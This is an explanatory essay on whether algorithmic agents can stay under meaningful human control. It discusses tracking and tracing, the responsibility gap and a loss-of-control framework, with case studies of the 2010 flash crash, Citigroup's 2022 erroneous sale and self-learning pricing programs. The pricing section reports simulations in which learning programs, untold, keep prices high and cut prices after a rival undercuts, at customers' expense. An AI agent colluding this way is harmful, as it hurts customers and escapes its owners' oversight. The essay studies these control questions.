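# Can algorithmic agents remain under meaningful human control?

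## What algorithmic agents are and what meaningful control requires

An algorithmic agent is a program that selects, decides or acts without a person directing each step. A news site's ranking program, for example, picks the stories that each reader sees first, and a trading program buys and sells shares in fractions of a second. The newest kind, the AI agent, uses a large language model (a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more of it) to plan a task and carry it out with ordinary software tools. It can open files, fill in forms, send messages and move money.

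Many researchers and governments want such programs to stay under "meaningful human control". The phrase came from the debate over autonomous weapons and is now also used for cars, surgery and hiring. Roughly, it means control strong enough that a system's behavior responds to human reasons and that some person can fairly be held responsible for it. People disagree about what this requires in practice.

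Algorithmic agents differ in how much they work out for themselves. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) sort them into five classes in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. A simple reflex agent, such as a thermostat, follows fixed if-then rules. A model-based agent also tracks the state of its surroundings. A goal-based agent plans how to reach a target, a utility-based agent scores the possible actions and takes the highest-scoring one, and a learning agent changes its behaviour with experience. A news ranker that scores every story by the chance of a click is utility-based, and it becomes a learning agent if it uses past clicks to adjust later scores.

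### Autonomy and loss of control

A machine is autonomous to the extent that it operates without direct, real-time human intervention. Adewumi and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy, taken from a 1990 model of intelligent control. A level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes around it, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) reserve the word "autonomy" for AI-driven systems and call anything that runs on fixed rules "automation". The broader definition, which covers both, is more useful for questions of control because an unsupervised fixed-rule program can do as much damage as one that learns.

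A program can act autonomously and still be under human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a delivery company. The company sets the routes and deadlines, and the drivers decide how to drive the truck and take the parcels out. The company directs them through constraints and incentives, such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target. As long as the parcels arrive on time, the drivers' independence does not reduce the company's control over deliveries. A system with almost no autonomy can also be out of control. If a heating system's thermostat takes only one reading a year, nobody controls the temperature of the room.

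### Where the human stands

Take a program that pays a company's invoices. It reads the bills that suppliers email, compares each one with the company's orders, and tells the bank to pay.

With a human in the loop, a clerk must approve each payment before it is made. With a human on the loop, the program makes payments by itself while the clerk watches a list of them and can stop any payment before the bank's evening cut-off. Under design-stage control, the finance director sets limits beforehand and nobody watches individual payments. For example, the program may pay only suppliers on an approved list, may not pay more than €5,000 at a time, and may not send money to a bank account that changed in the past month. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes close counterparts of these arrangements, using the terms denied,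 supervised and boxed autonomy from the weapons literature.

The director's rule about changed bank accounts, which she wrote months ago and has since forgotten, may stop more fraud than the clerk's approval does. His approval is a safeguard only to the extent that he can see what is wrong with an invoice and act on it. If his screen shows a name, an amount and a green button, and four hundred invoices arrive each morning, he will press the button. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for control, partly because a person can take part in a process without the information or the options to influence it. A person can also influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally.

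### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, based their account of meaningful human control on an older debate about whether people can be responsible for their actions if those actions have causes like everything else. Compatibilists hold that they can, because responsibility requires only the right sort of control over one's own conduct, not a power to step outside the chain of causes. If they are right, handing a decision to a machine does not by itself make responsibility disappear, as it would if responsibility depended on a special, uncaused human power of decision. One can then ask whether a person keeps the right sort of control while a machine does the work.

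In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory the Delft philosophers adapted, called the right sort of control "guidance control". It requires two things of the mental process that leads to an action. First, the process must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that across a fair range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. A person with agoraphobia does not meet this demand if she sees someone in trouble on the street, agrees that she ought to help, and still cannot leave the house. Second, the process must be the person's own. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of them, and she must base both beliefs on proper evidence. Brainwashed conduct does not meet this second demand because it responds to somebody else's reasons.

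Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then count the machine as part of the process through which a person acts. The finance director pays suppliers through the program, so the demands on her decision-making apply to her and the program together. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

A system meets the tracking condition when it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts of its situation. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Let P stand for "the goods on this invoice arrived". The program tracks P if two conditionals hold:

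- if P were true and the program checked, it would record the goods as arrived;
- if P were false and the program checked, it would not.

Both concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a clean record cannot establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. An invoice program that learned from three years of paid bills could go wrong in the same way, by learning to recognize suppliers' letterheads. It would then pay a forger who copied a letterhead, even if every payment it made last year was correct.

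The program's conduct has to change with the company's reasons as well as with the facts, such as when the company decides to dispute a bill. People have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose, so the condition does not demand perfection. Some of the improvement can also come from outside the software. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may stay under control on a road where cyclists have separate lanes, and a company can refuse any bill that arrives without a delivery number.

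The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold her to account for those effects. It is called tracing because responsibility can be traced back in time. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. With complex machines, it can also trace back to a different person. A pilot ought to check that the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty, or have others check for him. If he did so and a designer's mistake caused a collision, the responsibility traces to the designer.

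A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the invoice program compares bills with delivery records and holds back anything in dispute, so it tracks well enough. The engineers who sold it know that it sometimes misreads credit notes in foreign currencies, but they assume the customer's accountants will catch the mistakes. The finance director accepts that she answers for every payment, but after one sales presentation she believes the program reads everything correctly. Tracing fails, even though almost every payment is right, because no one both knows the program's limits and has accepted responsibility for its payments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar military case, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but commanders overestimate it. They hold that no one is responsible in that case, although nobody intended any misuse. A day's training for the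 director might be enough to fix the problem in the invoice case.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that such cases are unavoidable, Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), predates the Delft account. People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that machines that learn upset this practice because their makers and operators can in principle no longer predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held morally responsible or legally liable. Society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which no one is responsible under the traditional ways of assigning responsibility.

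One reply is that somebody chose to switch the machine on. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot predict the result, but cannot blame the coin for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this example to explain what owning a decision process involves, and it also applies to people who own or deploy algorithmic agents. A finance director who lets a program pay bills because it is convenient, knowing that it is unpredictable, has chosen to accept that unpredictability.

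Unlike the coin-tosser, who knows that the coin is random, the director in the example believed that her program was reliable. Whether she is at fault depends on whether she could and should have found out otherwise. The Delft account therefore gives users a duty to check the system before relying on it, and gives designers a duty to build it so that users can check. Some rules of civil liability require only a causal link to the harm, so a court could order a company to compensate a supplier even if nobody at the company did anything blameworthy. Criminal guilt, however, usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

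Matthias therefore overstated the responsibility gap, because unpredictability alone does not excuse people who knew about it. His argument holds only when the people who understand the machine are not the ones responsible for it. That is a fault in how they organised the work, and they can correct it.

### Objections to the concept

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but don't specify whose, so the reasons might belong to an operator, a designer or a legislature. Researchers on automated driving have since arranged these reasons on a scale, described by Calvert, from proximal reasons, which are close to the action, to distal ones, which are further removed from it. When a bill is due, the clerk's wish to have it paid by Friday is proximal, the company's wish to stay solvent is more distal, and society's wish to keep money from reaching criminals is more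 distal still.

The scale orders the reasons but does not determine which should take priority. Suppose the finance director knows that the invoice program judges invoices by their letterheads, but has compared the cost of forgeries with the cost of clerks and decided to accept the forgeries. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon does track reasons, because it serves the commander's own (wrong) ones, and they accept that a system can therefore be under meaningful human control and do evil. By the same reasoning, the invoice program would seem to track the director's reasons.

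That verdict fits badly with the theory's roots in guidance control. An addict who takes a drug has a motive for taking it but lacks the ability to respond to good reasons, meaning the facts that count in favour of stopping. If guidance control concerns good reasons, tracking should too, and then the director's program fails tracking whatever she wants. But on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is equally a good reason for everyone else. The director would then have no set of reasons that is hers alone, and tracking could not identify her as the person responsible. The neatest solution is to use tracking to determine whether the system behaves as good reasons require, and tracing to determine who is responsible for it. The director's program then fails tracking but passes tracing, and she is plainly to blame for it, which seems right.

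Another complaint is that "meaningful human control" has no single meaning. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that even supporters of the requirement have not settled what it demands. The human might be the engineer, the clerk, the supplier waiting for her money or the government. The control might be over the program's training data, the bills it may read, the payments it may make, or the choice to use such a program at all. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control*, are content with this openness. They take the word "meaningful" mainly as a signal that the concept still needs collective definition, which gives governments and campaigners a starting point for negotiation.

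That is a fair defence of a term in diplomacy, but it is little use to a finance director who has to decide what to check. The questions can be answered for a particular system, and the answers may reasonably differ from case to case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect such differences, and say that a robot in a hospital should respond more readily to a person's distress than a robot in a shop.

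The most practically important objection to the tracing condition is that it is too demanding when hundreds of people build a system. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, discuss this as the "problem of many hands", which gets worse when many sensors, processors and programs also interact. The original condition requires only one person with the right understanding, but even that can be difficult to meet. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the robustness of its software and the training of its operators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a procedure can assign someone a duty without making that person able to perform it.

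Calvert prefers to look at the whole chain, in which regulators, designers and users all have some control over the machine, at different distances from it. This describes how organisations work more accurately, but it can also bring back the problem of the engineers and the director, who each assumed that the other was dealing with the matter. Distributed control can satisfy the tracing condition only if someone is responsible for knowing how the parts fit together.

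### From conditions to design

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft group that includes engineers, philosophers and designers, translated tracking and tracing into four properties that people can build into a system.

The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated vehicle can operate, and the group would also specify where it ought to operate. The invoice program, for example, can pay any bill that matches an order, but the company might rule that it ought not to pay one that an employee has challenged.

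People and machines should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If a program enters "received" whenever a delivery note has a signature, but the clerk takes the word to mean that someone opened the box and counted the contents, the clerk will think uncounted deliveries have been counted.

The most consequential property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority over the system, and her authority should not exceed her ability to exercise it. A clerk who may formally stop any payment but has three seconds to judge each one has authority without ability, so blaming him for missing a forged invoice would make him a scapegoat.

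Finally, explicit links should connect the system's actions to human decisions in both directions. Whoever sets the €5,000 limit should know, when she sets it, that her choice has moral consequences. There should also be a record that lets anyone examining a bad payment readily find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but argue that tracing should be open to inspection.

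The group developed these properties through structured discussion among its members and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software, but did not test them on working systems. They call the properties necessary but not sufficient, and say the amount of each that is needed depends on the setting. Designers can therefore treat a missing property as a warning, but they have no threshold for deciding that a system is under meaningful human control.

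Chin and colleagues approach the subject from engineering and management, and begin by setting morality aside. They define control as the ability to "set and get goals", which means choosing goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and achieving them reliably. They name four requirements, and a failure in any of them can lead to a loss of control. Each requirement has a clear counterpart in the accounts department.

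- Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and later change them. A company that cannot alter its payment rules without the vendor's consent has lost part of this.
- There must be a working control loop of sensing, decision and intervention. If the director sees only a monthly total, sensing fails, and no stop button makes up for it.
- The system must have enough capacity for the disturbances it meets, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety. One clerk can deal with three suspicious bills and will drown in three thousand.
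- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A program tuned to pay on time will pay doubtful bills on time.

Control in this sense is relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function f(g, s) that takes a goal g and a system s and returns yes or no. Someone is in control of g if the function returns yes for at least one available system. The invoice company may be in control of paying promptly but not of paying only what it owes, even with the same software on the same day. Control is also relative to a person or group, since the vendor can have it while the customer does not. Under this definition, people can lose control without a machine gaining it, and even quite simple software can cause that loss through disruption.

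By this definition, a gang that uses an invoice program to steal is in control. The definition therefore cannot replace tracking and tracing, which connect control to good reasons and to someone accountable. It is useful for diagnosing failures, however. An investigator who knows only that tracking failed still has to find the cause, while this definition can help identify a specific fault that a company can fix, such as the director's figures arriving a month late.

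There remains the position of everyone outside the company. A supplier who has not received her money sees an empty account and nothing of the program, its limits or its logs. Someone may in fact be responsible while nobody outside can establish who. Four questions therefore apply to any algorithmic agent at work in the world:

1. Who was meant to control it? The answer may be an operator, a designer, a manager or a regulator, and sometimes each believed that it was another.
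2. What could that person see and do? This covers the information that reached them, the time they had, and whether their authority matched their ability.
3. How did outsiders find out what happened? They may have had records, tests of their own, a leak, or only the damage.
4. Who answered for it? Someone may have paid compensation, taken the blame or changed the system, and these need not be the same person, or the person who had the control.

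## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) points out that no news explained the fall. Many of the buyers and sellers were programs with different owners, and probably hardly any of those owners wanted the combined result of their programs' trading.

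Two US regulators investigated the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures, which are contracts whose value depends on a later price. Their staffs published a joint report on 30 September 2010, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote its account of the day at length in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*. The account begins with a future called the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall in prices can sell E-minis, so that if prices do fall, a gain on the futures makes up for the loss on the shares.

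### From 2:32 to 3:08

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The trade press identified the company as Waddell & Reed, and Daly called its program unsophisticated in *The Telltale Trade*. The program targeted sales equal to 9% of the contracts traded across the market in the previous minute. It took no account of price or how long the sale should last.

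At first there were enough buyers among long-term investors, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds) and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheaper E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

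At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where all E-minis trade, stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a cascade of standing sell orders, each pushing the price down far enough to trigger the next, would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened with an auction, prices steadied at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

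Many shares kept falling. In its own account of the incident, CME Group traced the shares of three large companies, Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture. The New York Stock Exchange interrupted normal trading in each of them between 2:45:52 and 2:50:36, but brokers' systems sent the orders on to other venues, possibly with fewer buyers, and the prices continued to drop. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

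### Why the selling sped up

Limiting sales to a small share of the volume is normally careful, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers and a large sale moves the price less. According to an explanation quoted by Benefits Canada, a trade magazine, higher volume on 6 May did not necessarily make it easier to find a buyer. Fast traders were selling the same contracts to one another again and again, which became known as "hot potato" trading. In the slides for *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle (2014) described how this extra volume sped up a seller whose sales were set at 9% of the volume.

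Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute. In the next minute the program sells 9% of that, or 900. If the buyers keep all 900, total volume for that minute is 10,900, and the program sells 981 in the following minute.

Now suppose fast traders pass the contracts along, so that each changes hands six times within the minute before someone keeps it. The same 900 contracts then add 5,400 to the volume, bringing the total to 15,400. The program next sells 1,386 contracts, although no additional lasting buyer has appeared.

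| Minute | Each contract trades once | Six times | Twelve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 4 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |

If *S* is the number of contracts the program sells in one minute and *m* is the number of times each contract trades, the program sells 0.09 × (10,000 + *mS*) contracts in the next minute. Sales level off at 989 a minute when *m* is 1 and at about 1,957 when *m* is 6. When *m* is above roughly 11, sales keep growing, because each contract sold causes the sale of more than one contract a minute later.

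The real figures fit this pattern. The program sold its first 35,000 contracts in about thirteen minutes, or 2,700 a minute. If it kept to its target of 9% of trading volume, the whole market was trading around 30,000 contracts a minute, compared with an average of 5,900 over the three previous days. At that average market volume, the full sale would have taken more than two hours. The figures cannot prove the pattern, because some of the extra volume must have come from frightened investors and trading was heavy throughout the day.

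### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the buyer's and seller's accounts. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day but never held much at once. They classed the sixteen busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, as market makers. The sixteen accounted for 34% of trading over the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

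The group then asked whether these traders behaved differently as prices fell. For every second, they compared the change in each type of trader's holdings with price changes in that second and the twenty before it. They estimated this relationship from the calmer days and tested whether it shifted between 2:32 and 2:45:28. They found a shift for the market makers but no significant shift for the high-frequency traders, though thirteen minutes of data could be too little to detect a modest one.

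The sixteen accounts may still have made the fall worse. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while long-term sellers outsold long-term buyers by almost 34,000 during the fall, so they could not have absorbed the selling without abandoning the way they normally traded. But shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped significantly further as they did so. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from their comparison of holdings and prices, since each affects the other. Still, selling quickly whenever holdings build up can do damage when almost everyone else is selling too, even though it is harmless on most days.

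The same records suggest that these firms were good at trading just before a price moved. On the calmer days, they made about 34% of the purchases that accepted a standing offer to sell. Their share was 58% in the last hundred contracts before the price rose and 15% in the first hundred afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues think this looks more like taking advantage of slower traders' outdated offers than like traditional market making, in which a firm stands ready to buy when others want to sell.

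### The dispute over the cause

The joint report treated the fund's sale as the trigger. The exchange in Chicago contested this, according to Fortune (2016), and many others criticised it. Nautilus noted one reason for doubt, which is that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. The findings of Kirilenko and colleagues are not fully independent support for the report, because it drew on an early version of their study.

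In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) put more weight on the links between markets. They present evidence that arbitrage between trading venues broke down, which left a large seller dependent on the buyers in one venue. They wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that prices had stopped matching across venues just before the crash, and that the stocks in which arbitrage failed first were also the first to crash. They call their evidence suggestive. Such a breakdown explains why a sale that the whole market could have absorbed might overwhelm part of it, and it is compatible with the joint report's account of the trigger.

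In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, at the request of the US Department of Justice. The authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about selling pressure by placing large orders that one intends to cancel. In November 2016, he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (CFTC, 2016). A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders on several days, including the day of the crash.

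That admission concerns the state of the market, not the cause of the collapse. Aldrich and colleagues judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash, and found that the joint report's explanation fitted the data. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have settled the matter, because their records covered only completed trades and a successful spoof order is never executed. The fund's sale remains the best-supported trigger, but it could set off the crash only because the market was already short of buyers, and Sarao may have made that shortage somewhat worse.

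### Who was in control

The fund's program sold at the pace set for it, the fast traders kept their holdings small, and the stop-loss orders triggered sales once prices fell to the levels their owners had chosen. All of this followed the owners' instructions, but tracking also requires responding to the reasons behind an instruction and to the facts. The 9% rule was meant to avoid pushing the price down, but the program kept responding to volume even after volume no longer indicated willing buyers. A minimum price would have made the program stop, but would have left the fund partly unhedged.

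No one owned the market as a whole, so its behavior could not track an owner's reasons. Exchanges and regulators wanted orderly prices, but they could affect trading only through rules written beforehand, and the rule that worked best that afternoon applied to only one exchange.

Tracing is just as difficult. The fund's staff could have understood their own program, and they had about thirteen minutes to notice the falling price and stop the program, so speed only partly excuses them. But they could not have known how few contracts the fast traders would hold, or that some of the sell orders on their screens were false. The exchange showed traders the prices and sizes of nearby orders but not who had placed them. The designers of the five-second pause came closest to understanding the joint behaviour. They had foreseen a cascade and prepared for it, since no one watching a screen could have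 stepped in within the same second.

Sarao had faced 22 charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, but in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported. He had already spent four months in a London jail. He was punished for his own fraud and spoofing, which leaves open who, if anyone, should answer for the way the programs interacted.

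### Why anyone could study it

Investigators could reconstruct the crash because the exchange gives the CFTC its trading records, which identify each account. Kirilenko and his three co-authors had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the agency reviewed how they grouped the accounts and presented the results before they published their study. Outside researchers would have seen prices and quantities but could not have told a fast trader from a pension fund.

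Even with these powers, the work was slow. The staffs published preliminary findings after twelve days, according to the *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). The full report took almost five months, and an advisory committee's recommendations followed in February 2011, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The E-mini was easier to investigate than shares because it trades on one exchange. Shares trade on many, and in 2010 no single record tracked orders across venues.

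Records are also of limited use to people who don't know what to look for. Sarao was arrested almost five years after the crash. He then showed investigators videos of his own trading and taught them to recognise manipulation in the lists of waiting orders, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. The government used what it learned to reprogram its detection software, and prosecutors later charged more than a dozen other people with spoofing.

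### Pauses, limits and a record of every order

The first remedy dealt with shares that had kept falling after the New York Stock Exchange interrupted trading in them. Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC announced that the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body had proposed a five-minute pause that would apply to a stock on every venue at once. A permanent system has since replaced that pause. It bars trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price and stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band.

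Market-wide circuit breakers already existed in 2010, but the fall was too small to set them off. Regulators later lowered the thresholds. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops trading for fifteen minutes, except late in the day, and a 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day. The 7% breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020.

A second remedy acts before an order reaches an exchange. A rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010 requires American brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits or appear to be mistakes. British rules also require trading firms to have limits that prevent mistaken orders.

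The third remedy, the consolidated audit trail, is a database meant to track every order in American shares and options from entry to execution or cancellation, so it can show the cancelled orders that a record of completed trades omits. The SEC ordered its creation in 2012, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It is the least settled of the three remedies. Critics object to its cost and to the personal data it gathers, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for funding it. It also excludes futures, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to match its records with the Chicago exchange's.

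### The Citigroup sale of 2 May 2022

Preset limits help only if a firm has put them in the right place. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollars. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order got through.

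The trader did check the total, but the field that displayed it relied on a price feed that was down. The software substituted a price of −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large British banks and investment firms, 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. The trader overrode the remaining warnings together, without scrolling through them, and then clicked "OK" on a last box that gave the correct remaining total of about $196 billion.

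Citigroup's trading algorithm split the sale into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, and further automatic checks suspended most of the orders. Even so, the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares in fourteen minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Several people besides the trader could have stopped the sale. The team that normally watched Citigroup's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk's staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market and did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup. A second monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the warnings, sent an email twenty minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order.

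The trader had the authority to cancel everything, and the last box contained enough information to justify doing so. But a list of 711 warnings that anyone can dismiss with one click is a poor way to alert a person to a problem, and the one figure the trader relied on was false. Responsibility is much easier to assign here than in 2010, and it lies mainly with the firm. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the total value of such an order since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. Early in the pandemic, the firm had also raised the price move that triggered a suspension of sales in a stock from 5% to 15%, and it had not reviewed the change since. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls in the preceding years.

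Citigroup added the missing limit eleven days after the sale. In 2024 the two regulators fined it a combined £61.6 million, the Bank of England announced. The PRA also found that the firm had tested its trading systems only one at a time and had never followed an order through all of them to the market. Such a test could have exposed the gaps between one system's checks and the next.

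## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Two competing shops can end up overcharging their customers without anyone at either shop planning it, if each lets a program set its prices and learn by trial and error what earns the most. In May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's activity and produced a result that hardly any of their owners wanted. When pricing programs settle on a high price, however, the owners profit at their customers' expense, so the people closest to the programs have little reason to interfere.

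Pricing software is common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study which found that, by 2015, more than a third of the sellers of about 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices. Older programs follow rules that a person wrote, but *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27% of companies selling pricing software describe theirs as self-learning.

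### Two programs in an artificial market

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether self-learning programs would collude if nobody told them to. They simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period both firms set a price at the same time, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

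*q*₁ = e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1).

If both firms charge the competitive price, about 1.47, neither can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, about 1.92, maximizes their combined profit. The programs could choose among fifteen prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

Each firm's program used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. The program observed the two prices from the previous period and its own profit. It kept a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each of the fifteen prices it could charge next. Each cell, Q(*s*, *a*), contained an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging price *a* after the price pair *s*. In that total, each period's profit counted 95% as much as profit one period earlier.

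After every period the program corrects the cell it has just used:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = 0.85 × old Q(*s*, *a*) + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × highest Q in the next row).

Suppose the old estimate is 6.00, the program earns 0.32, and the best cell in the row it reaches next contains 6.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 5.89), or about 6.03. The price did slightly better than the old estimate, so the program becomes slightly more likely to choose it.

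A program that always picked the best-looking cell would learn nothing about the other prices. The programs therefore start by choosing prices at random and do so less and less often. The chance of a random choice is e^(−0.000004*t*) after *t* periods, or 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues treated learning as complete once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. They ran 1,000 sessions. The programs exchanged no messages and began with no knowledge of the market.

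### Measuring the profit gain

To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues calculated a profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A profit gain of 0 means the firms earn what they would under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a perfect cartel. Suppose prices are in euros and there are 10,000 potential customers. By the demand formula, each firm earns about €2,229 a period at the competitive price and €3,375 at the monopoly price. If both charge €1.78, each earns €3,230. The profit gain is then (3,230 − 2,229) / (3,375 − 2,229), or 87%.

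The programs' average profit gain was 85%, and it stayed between 70% and 90% when Calvano and colleagues varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. Changes to the market reduced it further, though not to zero.

| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Mild random swings in demand | 80% |
| Stronger random swings in demand | 70% |
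| Another firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

When each period's profit counted for only 35% as much as the one before, the gain fell to 16%, and most of that could come from rounding in the list of prices. Programs that could not remember the last prices also set prices close to the competitive level. Both results fit the idea that the programs keep prices high because of what a rival might do next.

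### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program may have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. Economists usually reserve the term for high prices that firms maintain by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Calvano and colleagues therefore took pairs of programs that had finished learning, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both set their own prices again.

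If both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut raised profit immediately, but the price war that followed left the program that had undercut 3–4% worse off overall. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, and nobody had programmed any of these responses. Calvano and colleagues thought a system drifting back to its resting point would not make these further cuts.

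Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same high prices and the same fall and recovery, but they doubt that the fall is a punishment. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival, the rival still cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, the two finished tables led back to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 possible starting points. Such a pair returns to its usual prices after any disturbance, so its recovery from a price cut is little evidence of how it responds to cheating.

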